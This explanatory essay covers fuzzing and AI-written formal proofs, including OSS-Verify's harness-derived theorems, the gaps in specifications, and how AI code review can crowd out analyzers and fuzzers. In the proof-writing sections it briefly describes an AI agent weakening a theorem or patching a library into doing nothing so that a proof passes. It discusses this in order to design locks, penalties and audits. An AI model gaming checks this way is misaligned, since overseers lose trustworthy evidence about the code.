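*OverrideFuzz* (Qiu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis about a fuzzer for script interpreters, argues that the economic case for specialised fuzzers like the one it presents gets weaker as language models get better at analysing source code. Fuzzing became popular because expert time is expensive and computer time is cheap. A language model makes the expert work cheaper, since it can read an interpreter's source code and reason about which unusual inputs might break it.

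OverrideFuzz looks for subtle bugs that can occur when an object defined by a script runs its own code in the middle of a built-in operation, for instance to empty an array while the interpreter is writing to it. Qiu designed the fuzzer to generate many such objects and ran it for up to 24 hours on each of three interpreters. It produced inputs that resembled known bugs but found no new bugs. This doesn't tell us much about fuzzing in general, because Qiu used a single desktop computer and the fuzzer often discarded a whole test after one faulty line. Qiu also did not run a language model on the same interpreters for the thesis.

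Qiu concludes that fuzzers and models complement each other. A fuzzer can identify code where its coverage grows in unusual ways, which a model can then read closely. A fuzzer can also take over when a model would otherwise try one input after another, since each attempt by the model costs far more than a fuzzer's run. Fuzzing continues in this arrangement but is no longer the main method.

The V8 results support keeping fuzzers alongside AI, because Fuzzilli found vulnerabilities that BigSleep missed. They don't settle Qiu's economic argument, because V8 is an unusually valuable target and Google already had the fuzzer. The cost of building a fuzzer matters more for a smaller project, but AI lowers that cost too. If an agent can write a decompiler for a language with almost no existing tools, it can probably write a specialised fuzzer. The project would then mainly pay for computing time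 and for people to sort through the crashes.

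## Formal proofs written by AI: how they are made and what they establish

AI agents can now write formal proofs about real software that would once have taken specialists many years to write. The proofs are reliable because a small program checks every step. But each proof establishes only the statement somebody chose to prove, and some of the new proofs cover far less of a program than the word "verified" suggests.

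### What a proof cost before AI

The best-known verified program is the operating-system kernel seL4. As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof of its correctness took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, so the proof took about ten times as much work as the program. At the same rate, an equally deep proof of the compression library zlib, which has about 17,000 lines, would take forty person-years.

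The seL4 proof is unusually strong. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification describes, on every input. The seL4 project notes that this also rules out common classes of bug, including buffer overflows, null pointer errors and memory leaks. The proofs still rest on assumptions, and some of the properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

Few companies followed seL4's example. According to Kleppmann, this is because bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers less reason to pay for proofs. Even a willing company would have had trouble hiring, since by his guess only a few hundred people in the world could do the work.

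### Why invented proof steps do little harm

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that language models would make formal verification mainstream, because their tendency to invent facts matters little in this task. An invented fact in a code review can mislead a developer, whereas a proof checker rejects an invented step in a proof and the model has to try again. A poor prover therefore wastes time and money, but it can't establish a false theorem unless the checker has a bug.

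People can then concentrate on deciding what to prove. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) wrote the initial specifications and invariants themselves, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs. Their design, like many fast processors, can execute a later instruction before an earlier one that is still waiting for data. They proved that it never produces a result forbidden by the rules of its instruction set, for any program and any number of cores. The theorem does not cover the caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.

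Machine checking can also expose gaps in human arguments. Lee and Kang found that an earlier argument about similar processors relied on invariants too weak to justify its steps.

A proof checker does not stop an agent from proving an easier statement than the one people wanted. An agent rewarded for finishing a proof has a reason to weaken the statement when the original is false, which is when the program has a bug. A system that lets AI write proofs therefore needs a way to lock the statement before the agent starts.

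### From a fuzz harness to a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, and the proofs for 32 of them are public. Their system, OSS-Verify, takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses that the projects already maintained for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the process:

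1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, it adds the usual memory checks, which turn an invalid access into a crash.
2. OSS-Verify combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process. From these, it generates a theorem: on every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed check.
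3. Claude writes a proof of the theorem in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs.
4. Rocq's checker accepts the proof or rejects it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. OSS-Verify generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one instead.

The theorem covers all inputs below 64 MB, while a fuzzer using the same harness can test only a tiny fraction of them. At a million inputs per second, a fuzzer would try about 30 trillion in a year, which is fewer than the number of different six-byte inputs. Some of the bugs that Claude found appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

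A program generates the theorem from the compiled code, so Claude can't quietly weaken it. Claude could still cheat by patching the code, for example by changing a library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. OSS-Verify discourages this by penalising patches and giving credit for proofs of which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for audit.

The proofs cover 239 harnesses across all 123 libraries, and work on them exposed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It is three times as long as the 2009 seL4 proof but establishes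 a much weaker property. Length matters less now that nobody has to write or read the proof, but someone still pays for the text the model generates. Lim and colleagues list this among the costs that must fall before verification becomes routine. The cost also recurs with each new release, because each theorem is about one compiled program.

Some harnesses test for more than crashes. One for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and fail if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this harness never fails also shows that the library loses no data in the round trip. But a library that copied its input unchanged in both directions would pass too, so the proof doesn't establish that the library compresses anything.

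Claude also worked from richer specifications. It proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format. In another experiment, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that its behaviour matches that of CPython, the standard version. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. These tests helped check whether the formal description of Python was accurate, which a proof checker can't do.

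### What people still have to trust

The trusted base of an OSS-Verify proof has three parts. People must trust that the harness and the theorem express what they want from the library, and that the models of RISC-V and Linux match real machines. They must also trust Rocq's checker, along with the compiler that built it and the operating system and hardware it runs on. They don't have to trust Claude. They also don't have to trust the compiler that built the library, because the proof is about the compiled program itself.

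The proofs cover single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file. They don't address errors in the timing between threads, in loading shared libraries or in faulty hardware. The proofs are also for RISC-V processors and a simple C standard library called musl, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual and more complex C standard library on Linux. The theorem wouldn't cover an error that a compiler introduces only in the x86 version.

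Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a first step towards closing this gap. Zellic and V12 used AI models and expert guidance to prove a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc, from launch to exit. Even a simple program that uses glibc is hard to analyse, because glibc does a lot of work before the program's own code starts, including comparing text with the function `strcmp`. The version of `strcmp` that glibc selects for the processor in question has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 branches in musl's version for RISC-V.

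The x86 theorem holds under narrower conditions than its headline suggests. It assumes one particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, though it restricts what the program may output in that case. But the project was only about six weeks old when Leip announced it.

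A bug in the trusted base can make a program fail even when its proof is valid. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author fuzzed a verified version of zlib, written in Lean, and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs depend on. In this case, fuzzing was a useful check on formally verified software.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) builds such checks into the process. Its AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof, and each piece of code must pass four kinds of check. It must first pass an automatic prover. It must then give the published answers on official test cases and work with independent programs such as OpenSSL. The last check measures whether the running time depends on secret data. This check is needed because an encryption function can return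 the right answer for every input and still reveal its key through small differences in timing, which the prover has no built-in way to test for.

### A proved harness and a bug on the second read

A proof about a fuzz harness can also miss bugs in the library's ordinary source code. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that has three functions. One opens a stream of data and returns a *handle*, a record that stores the size of the data and the current position. The second copies the next few bytes into the caller's buffer and moves the position forward, and the third closes the handle. Here is a simplified version of the read function:

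```
int read_chunk(handle *h, char *out, size_t want) {
    if (h->at >= h->size) return 0;       // no data left
    if (want > h->size) want = h->size;   // the bug
    memcpy(out, h->data + h->at, want);
    h->at += want;
    return want;
}
```

The third line limits the request to the size of the whole stream, but the limit should be the number of bytes that remain, `h->size - h->at`.

The library's fuzz harness opens a handle, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the handle. The position is always 0 on that read, so the number of bytes remaining equals the size of the stream. The function copies all of a 50-byte stream and the first 64 bytes of a 5,000-byte stream, and it never reads past the end. OSS-Verify can therefore prove that the harness never crashes on any input within the 64 MB limit, and the proof is correct.

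But programs normally read a stream in pieces until nothing is left. Suppose a program opens a 64-byte stream and asks for 40 bytes twice:

| Read | Position before | Bytes left | Bytes copied | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 80 |

The second read copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream. In a real program, those bytes might belong to another user's message or contain a password. The caller did nothing wrong, since staying inside the stream is the library's job. Running the fuzzer longer on this harness wouldn't expose this bug, because no input can make the harness read twice.

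Lim and colleagues devised this library as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such bugs survive in the 123 real libraries. But real harnesses do leave out much of the code. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs and found that, on average, only 22.1% of a library's public functions appear in its harness.

### A harness for every legal use

To close this gap, Lim and colleagues propose a *verification harness*, in which the input determines which functions are called and in what order. In the handle example, the harness reads its input two bytes at a time. One byte selects an operation (open, read or close), and the other supplies a size. A 70-byte input can open a 64-byte stream and read 40 bytes twice. Since the theorem has to hold for every input, an attempt to prove it would fail on this input and expose the bug.

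The verification harness tracks whether a handle is open and skips any read or close that would be illegal. Calls in a completely random order would be useless, because the harness would soon read from a closed handle, and the resulting crash would be the caller's fault. The harness also keeps each request within the size of the caller's buffer. It does not restrict the data in the stream, because a library has to handle malformed data itself.

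Two AI agents work in parallel. One writes the harness and uses a coverage report to find functions that the harness never calls. The other extracts the rules for call order from the library's code and documentation and writes them in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, ¬read **W** open means that no read happens before the first open. A final step compares the harness with the rules and records which rule each restriction in the harness enforces.

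The new harnesses call far more of each library:

| Library | Public functions in the fuzz harness | Public functions in the verification harness |
|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd (compression) | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap (network capture) | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON (data format) | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish (web cache) | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of 29 libraries | 22.1% | 89.3% |

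These percentages measure only how many of the functions appear in the harness. Two of the old fuzz harnesses already reached 100%, but a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

A fuzzer can run the same verification harness today, without waiting for a proof. Lim and colleagues tried this and found new bugs. Proving that such a harness never crashes is much harder. In an ordinary fuzz harness, the prover follows one fixed series of calls from a fresh start, but in a verification harness the series can be of any length, and each call can change the data that later calls depend on. The prover therefore needs an invariant that holds after every legal series of calls, much as the interval analysis of the ten-slot array needed a range that held on every round of the loop.

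For the handle library, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size. Let p be the position, s the size, r the number of bytes requested and w the number copied. In a corrected library, w = min(r, s − p). If p ≤ s before the read, then afterwards

p + w ≤ p + (s − p) = s

so the invariant still holds, and by induction it holds after any number of reads. In the faulty library, w = min(r, s). The most this guarantees is p + w ≤ p + s, and in the example the position reaches 80 in a stream of 64 bytes.

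This invariant is simple, but one for a real library might have to describe linked records in memory and specify which function may free each of them. The prover also has to work with machine code, in which much of the original program's structure is no longer visible. Lim and colleagues haven't proved their harnesses but released them as open challenges, and they expect provers will need to get much better at finding invariants.

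A verification harness is also a specification that AI wrote, so it can be wrong. If it omits a legal call, the proof won't rule out bugs that depend on that call. The researchers inspected each harness by hand and compared it with the documentation. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too large for people to review properly. This is a serious limit on the method for now, because attackers have strong reasons to look for flaws in such libraries.

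### When AI writes the model or the specification

OSS-Verify starts from compiled code and existing harnesses. Many other projects ask a language model to describe the program in a formal language, state what the program should do and prove that it does so. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a recent example. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software development kit in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors.

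Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does formal verification, consider this a good way to find bugs but not a proof that the code is correct. Developers can check a suspected bug against the real code, so an inaccurate model at worst wastes some of their time. But if the model leaves out a step that can fail, a proof about the model can succeed even though the real program has a bug at that step.

Such mismatches between description and code are common. Tolmach and Klaus report results from SysMoBench, a test in which AI models write TLA+ descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. The SysMoBench team asked Claude to describe the etcd database's version of Raft, an algorithm that keeps several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the version in the original Raft paper. This description passed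 every check but had little to do with etcd.

In another case, an AI model wrote a description of how the coordination service ZooKeeper elects a leader. The real code stores one vote per server and replaces it when the server votes again. The AI's version kept the old votes as well. If server 2 votes for A and then switches to B, the real code keeps only the vote for B, but the AI's version keeps both and might elect A by counting a vote that is no longer valid.

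This error adds behaviour that the real system doesn't have, so it would tend to cause false alarms. Errors that remove behaviour are more dangerous, because they make the theorem easier to prove.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend replacing the language model with a translator that follows fixed rules. If the translator handles a construct wrongly, fixing one rule corrects the translation of every program that uses that construct. Researchers can also prove a translator correct, as they did for the C compiler CompCert. It takes less work to fuzz the formal model and the real program by running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some errors but can't prove that the two always agree.

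The specification can also be wrong even when the model of the program is right. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench*, by Cornish and colleagues, which deliberately gives AI systems some false statements to translate into Lean. One is that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. An AI system called Kimina translated the statement but made x a natural number.

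No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The theorem therefore applies to nothing, and in logic such a statement is true whatever its conclusion, so Lean would accept a proof of it. Similarly, every program would meet a specification for a shop's payment system that covered only orders with a total both below $0 and above $100. Cornish and colleagues found this kind of silent correction in all the specially trained translators they tested, and it was worst in those that were best at translating true statements.

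In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well-formed, but only 60.5% of all the translations had the intended meaning. If every faithful translation was also well-formed, about a third of those that Lean accepted were wrong. The study tested mathematical statements, so the rate for program specifications could be quite different.

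In a study of Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, some of the specifications that language models wrote omitted assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones.

The prover will expose only some faults in a specification. If the specification rejects a correct output, the proof fails and someone has to find out why. The proof usually also fails if the specification omits an assumption about the input, such as that a list is sorted before a fast search, because the program then has to handle lists it was never meant to receive. But if the specification accepts wrong outputs, the proof becomes easier, and nothing alerts the team. When researchers used language models as judges, the models missed a quarter of the faulty specifications, so a second model can't fully replace a human reader.

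### Assurance or a misleading label

Anthropic argues that AI has made bugs so easy to find and exploit that the standard defences are no longer enough, and that developers need ways to prove that bugs are absent. Lim and colleagues share that aim but warn that the word "verified" can give people false assurance about the whole library if the theorem covers only one sequence of calls.

The OSS-Verify proofs are a clear improvement on fuzzing, which shows only that the harness hasn't crashed on the inputs tried so far. The proofs establish that, on the modelled machine, the patched program can't crash on any input below 64 MB. The work also found hundreds of bugs, which is valuable even to someone who ignores the theorems.

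The proofs establish less than people expect from the word "verified". A developer who hears that cJSON is verified may reasonably assume that all of its functions are safe to call, but the harness contains only 6.5% of them. cJSON and seL4 are both widely known software with machine-checked proofs, but the seL4 proof establishes that the program does what it should, while the cJSON proof establishes only that a short test of the program never crashes.

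Defenders of AI-written proofs can answer that the statement being proved is far shorter than the proof, so people can check the statement themselves. Kleppmann accepts that writing a specification takes expertise and careful thought, but points out that it is much quicker than writing the proof by hand. He expects AI to help translate between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable.

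*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proved security properties of the Signal messaging app's software at the level of machine code. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs without help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it matched the approved specification. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but people need to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, or 0.4% of the total.

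These theorems also prove much more than the absence of crashes. They cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

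Critics can reply that 26,000 lines is still a lot to check, about three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. Part of it describes the processor, and later projects can reuse that part, so there should be less to check for each program. Checking the rest requires someone who understands both the formal language and what the software is for. Tolmach and Klaus note that seL4 needed years of expert work on its specification before any of the proofs mattered. Even for an ordinary queue shared by several threads, they point out, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations happen in a single step. AI can now do much of the proving, but a valid proof is of little use if these choices are wrong.

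The poor results for AI-written models and specifications count most against projects in which nobody reviews them. They count less against the Signal proofs, where people guided and approved the specification, and against OSS-Verify, where an automatic procedure turns an existing harness into the theorem. OSS-Verify's main weakness is that a typical harness covers little of a library. Better harnesses could fix much of that if provers can prove the resulting theorems.

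A narrow theorem can still be useful to people who know its limits. SP1 Hypercube is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The Ethereum Foundation notes, about a proof for this system, that a weaker statement can still help security specialists concentrate on the features that the proof doesn't cover. A suitable label for the handle library's proof would be "no crash with one open, one read and one close, on inputs below 64 MB, on the modelled RISC-V machine", so that a reviewer would know to try a second read.

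## How AI review could push other methods out

Even an honestly labeled narrow proof has to compete for money and attention with an AI reviewer that finds new bugs every week. A company could stop paying for proofs, fuzzing or static analysis without anyone deciding that AI review is an adequate substitute. It may need to save money, or its engineers may be too busy with AI findings to maintain the other tools.

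### A budget that doesn't grow

Suppose a team spends $200,000 a year on checking code and wants to add AI review for $60,000. If its budget stays the same, it has to cut $60,000 elsewhere. It could drop its analyzer licence or spend fewer hours on fuzz harnesses. It could also keep both and cancel a yearly test by outside hackers.

Many good fuzzers and analyzers are free, so dropping one mostly saves computing and staff time. The loss is easy to overlook because there is no contract to cancel. An engineer just stops repairing the harnesses when the code changes.

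The budget may grow if the AI reviewer's first results alarm managers. Outside rules can also protect a method. For example, a firm that relies on sound analysis to certify aircraft software can't decide on its own to replace it with AI review.

When budgets are tight, managers are likely to decide which tool to cut by comparing what each has found recently. That comparison is unfair to whichever tool runs second.

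### The tool that runs second looks worse

Imagine a program with 100 flaws. A static analyzer finds 40 of them, an LLM reviewer finds 70, and 32 are the same flaws.

| | LLM finds it | LLM misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer finds it | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Analyzer misses it | 38 | 22 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Before the team had AI review, the analyzer reported 40 flaws. Now the LLM runs first, developers fix the 70 flaws it finds, and the analyzer reports only 8. The analyzer looks 80% less useful, although it works as well as before. If the team drops it, 30 flaws remain instead of 22, an increase of 36%. If the analyzer had run first, the LLM would have reported 38 flaws instead of 70 and would have looked 46% less useful.

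*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey of Google developers about the company's compile-time checks. Developers considered 74% of the issues real problems when the compiler flagged them in new code, but only 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. Sadowski and colleagues call this a "survivor effect", because testing and code review have usually caught the serious errors in existing code.

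The analyzer's lower yield matters because it raises the cost of each extra flaw found. If the analyzer costs $40,000 a year, mostly for reading its reports, that cost has risen from $1,000 to $5,000 per flaw. The team should ask whether finding the 8 extra flaws is worth $40,000; how many the analyzer used to find is irrelevant. If a missed flaw costs the company $20,000 on average, dropping the analyzer saves $40,000 but loses $160,000. At $3,000 per missed flaw, the loss is only $24,000, so dropping it saves money.

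A single comparison can also understate the analyzer's value, because an LLM's findings change between runs and between model versions. If an update reduced the LLM's findings to 50 and the overlap to 20, the analyzer would add 20 flaws instead of 8. Keeping the analyzer therefore partly protects against a bad update.

The effect is strongest when the tools find mostly the same flaws and managers look only at recent totals. A team can avoid the mistake by running both tools separately on the same code for a few months and counting the flaws that only one finds.

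### Why buyers notice bugs but not lost guarantees

An AI review gives its buyer a list of bugs, each with a severity and an explanation, while a sound analyzer that raises no alarms produces an empty report. The empty report means the code has none of the kinds of bugs the analyzer checks for, and that guarantee may be more valuable than a list of bugs. But the report looks the same as one from a tool that checked very little.

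Losing the guarantee is just as hard to notice. Dropping the analyzer doesn't make the company's existing code less safe, but the guarantee ends without warning the next time someone changes the code. If a programmer adds an out-of-bounds write in March and an attacker finds it two years later, investigators will trace the break-in to that line of code but probably not to the cancelled analyzer licence. If no attacker ever finds it, cancelling the licence will look like a sensible way to save money.

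The security consultancy SRLabs argues that vulnerability counts are a poor measure even of what AI review achieves. A finding in open-source software helps people only after the maintainers accept it, merge a fix and release a new version, and other projects adopt that version. When findings arrive faster than people can verify them, SRLabs says, "teams optimize for closing items, not for reducing risk". Vulnerability counts are an even worse measure of methods that provide guarantees, because a guarantee adds nothing to the count.

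Buyers who dropped an analyzer would notice the loss if a customer or regulator asked them for evidence that a class of bug was absent. A team can also make the loss visible by reporting how much of its code is covered by a proof or a sound analysis, alongside its bug count. Managers would then see that coverage fall if the team dropped the analyzer.

### When AI findings use up engineers' time

AI review can also displace other methods by finding more real problems than a project can handle. Somebody has to assess each report, and in a small project that is often the person who maintains the fuzz harnesses. If the reports keep coming, that person has to put off work on the harnesses.

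Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. He closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws, on 1 February 2026 because of junk reports, many written by AI. The junk had mostly stopped by spring, but the workload grew. According to his post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled. About 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, and a growing share of the rest described ordinary bugs.

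Good reports also take longer to assess than bad ones. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that assessing an issue takes hours to days, though fixing it is usually quick. Even at five hours each, 100 reports would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, and yield about 16 vulnerabilities.

People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) adds that many senders know too little to answer maintainers' questions, so the maintainers get less help. Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) cites a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI contributions hit large projects hardest and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

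Companies may face a milder version of this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of AI review on 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

But overload doesn't always displace the older tools. Stenberg's slides list nonstop fuzzing, static analyzers and memory checkers among curl's defences, along with AI review. A fuzzer already running needs little attention until it finds something. Busy maintainers are more likely to put off writing harnesses for new code than to stop the fuzzer, so fuzzing could gradually cover a smaller share of the program.

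The overload would shrink if the people who run AI scans did more of the checking. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

### Skills that people stop practising

If AI review finds most bugs, fewer engineers may learn to read an analyzer's alarms or judge whether a fuzz harness is any good. The older tools then become harder to use well, which gives teams another reason to drop them.

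*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a loop. The researchers used a language model to help analyse a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. In their theory, AI-written code increases the amount of code to review, so people review it less thoroughly. They then learn less from reviewing and spend less time writing code, which makes them worse reviewers. The researchers present this theory as untested and built from what practitioners say. It also concerns human code review, so applying it to fuzzing or formal verification extends it beyond what it covers.

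*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that developers who delegate more work to AI may gradually lose the skill to assess security-critical code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that the engineers now think about security mostly when reviewing code instead of when writing it. If AI takes over the review as well, they may get little practice assessing security at either stage.

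This loop matters less for formal verification, because few people could write proofs even before AI. Engineers can still practise deciding what to prove by writing specifications themselves or checking the ones AI writes. A team that accepts AI-written specifications without reading them would lose that skill when it most needs it.

### Shared tools that few people maintain

Many companies rely on open-source analyzers and on fuzzing services that others run. These tools need constant work, because analyzers need rules for new libraries and fuzzing harnesses break when a program changes. If companies spend their time on private AI scans instead of maintaining the shared tools, those tools find fewer bugs, and companies have less reason to use them.

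Each company may have too little reason to prevent this on its own. Suppose repairing a harness costs $2,000 and saves 50 companies $200 each. The repair is worth $10,000 in total, but any company that pays for it alone loses $1,800.

Analyzers can depend heavily on contributors. Sadowski and colleagues report that by January 2018, 162 people had contributed 733 checks to Error Prone, Google's compile-time checker for Java. If a tool like this lost half its contributors, it would keep running but slowly fall behind the code it checks.

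The evidence that other methods are being neglected is indirect. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning that AI coding tools add review work for maintainers while many projects lack reliable funding. The warning covers open-source projects in general and doesn't mention any analyzer or fuzzing service that has declined.

A sponsor with enough at stake could prevent this kind of displacement, as Google does by paying for OSS-Fuzz. AI can also reduce the work of maintaining harnesses by repairing them. The companies that develop AI also have a reason to help, because systems like OSS-Verify would have fewer harnesses to start from if projects stopped maintaining them.

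### What people do after a clean AI review

A developer who sees a clean AI review may decide the code doesn't need fuzzing, or may read the code less carefully. One respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that colleagues would reason, "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*.

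In an experiment reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment used far weaker models than today's and tested writing code rather than reviewing it.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some developers reviewed the code without a prior review, some started from a GPT-4 review, and some started from a review that named every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as AI-written.

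| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The AI review in this experiment steered developers' attention. GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who started from them mostly examined the lines GPT-4 had pointed to and found few other problems. GPT-4 reported nothing for one program with four planted problems, so a clean review can be badly wrong. The experiment doesn't show overconfidence, because the differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant.

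Evidence about AI-written code suggests the opposite. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* and found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two security patches, then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored the label, but those who changed their choice tended to switch to the supposedly human patch.

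People may not act as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. The developers were more likely to accept wrong changes when the code was complex.

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for human-written pull requests. But they cite another study in which reviewers became less careful over time, and their own results on independent review depend on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer.

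These studies show that many people are wary of AI as an author. They may still trust it as a reviewer, because a review that reports no problems gives even a suspicious developer nothing specific to examine.

A team that skips the fuzzer after a clean AI review can lose much of the review's benefit and still be better off than before it used AI review. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 modules are flawed and the reviewer finds 70 of these. This version adds a fuzzer that finds half of all flaws, independently of the reviewer, and assumes the team fixes everything either method finds.

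| What the team does | Flawed modules left |
|---|---|
| Fuzzes everything, without AI review | 50 |
| Fuzzes everything and uses AI review | 15 |
| Uses AI review and skips fuzzing where it finds nothing | 30 |

The team that skips fuzzing leaves twice as many flaws as it would if it used both methods, but still fewer than it left with fuzzing alone. But if the AI reviewer found only 40 of the 100 flawed modules, skipping fuzzing would leave 60, more than the team left before it had AI.

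The simplest remedy is to run the fuzzer regardless of what the AI review finds. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing human reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review. This saves no time, but it prevents the comments from determining where reviewers look.

### When a scanner deserves to go

Developers abandoned static analyzers long before AI could review code. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers. All of them considered the tools useful, but false alarms and the way the tools presented warnings put them off. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers and found complaints about false alarms in more than two-thirds of them. Some papers suggested that teams used their tools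 less and less until the tools served no purpose. Wadhams (2024), in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, describes a separate assessment of 46 tools, in which more than half gave too little detail in their warnings and more than three-quarters suggested poor fixes.

Sadowski and colleagues describe three attempts by Google to get its developers to use FindBugs, a Java analyzer that matches patterns of faulty code. Google first put the findings on a dashboard, but few people opened it. Then, during one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and fixed 640. Finally, Google posted the warnings in code reviews, but developers lost confidence in them, and the company ended the experiment in 2011.

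Google later moved many simple checks into the compiler, where it allowed no effective false positives. Developers who received automatic fixes for old code were mostly pleased, and only 2% objected. A method that worked better for those developers had replaced FindBugs, which hardly seems a loss. If an AI reviewer finds most of what a noisy scanner finds and much else, a company may be right to make a similar switch.

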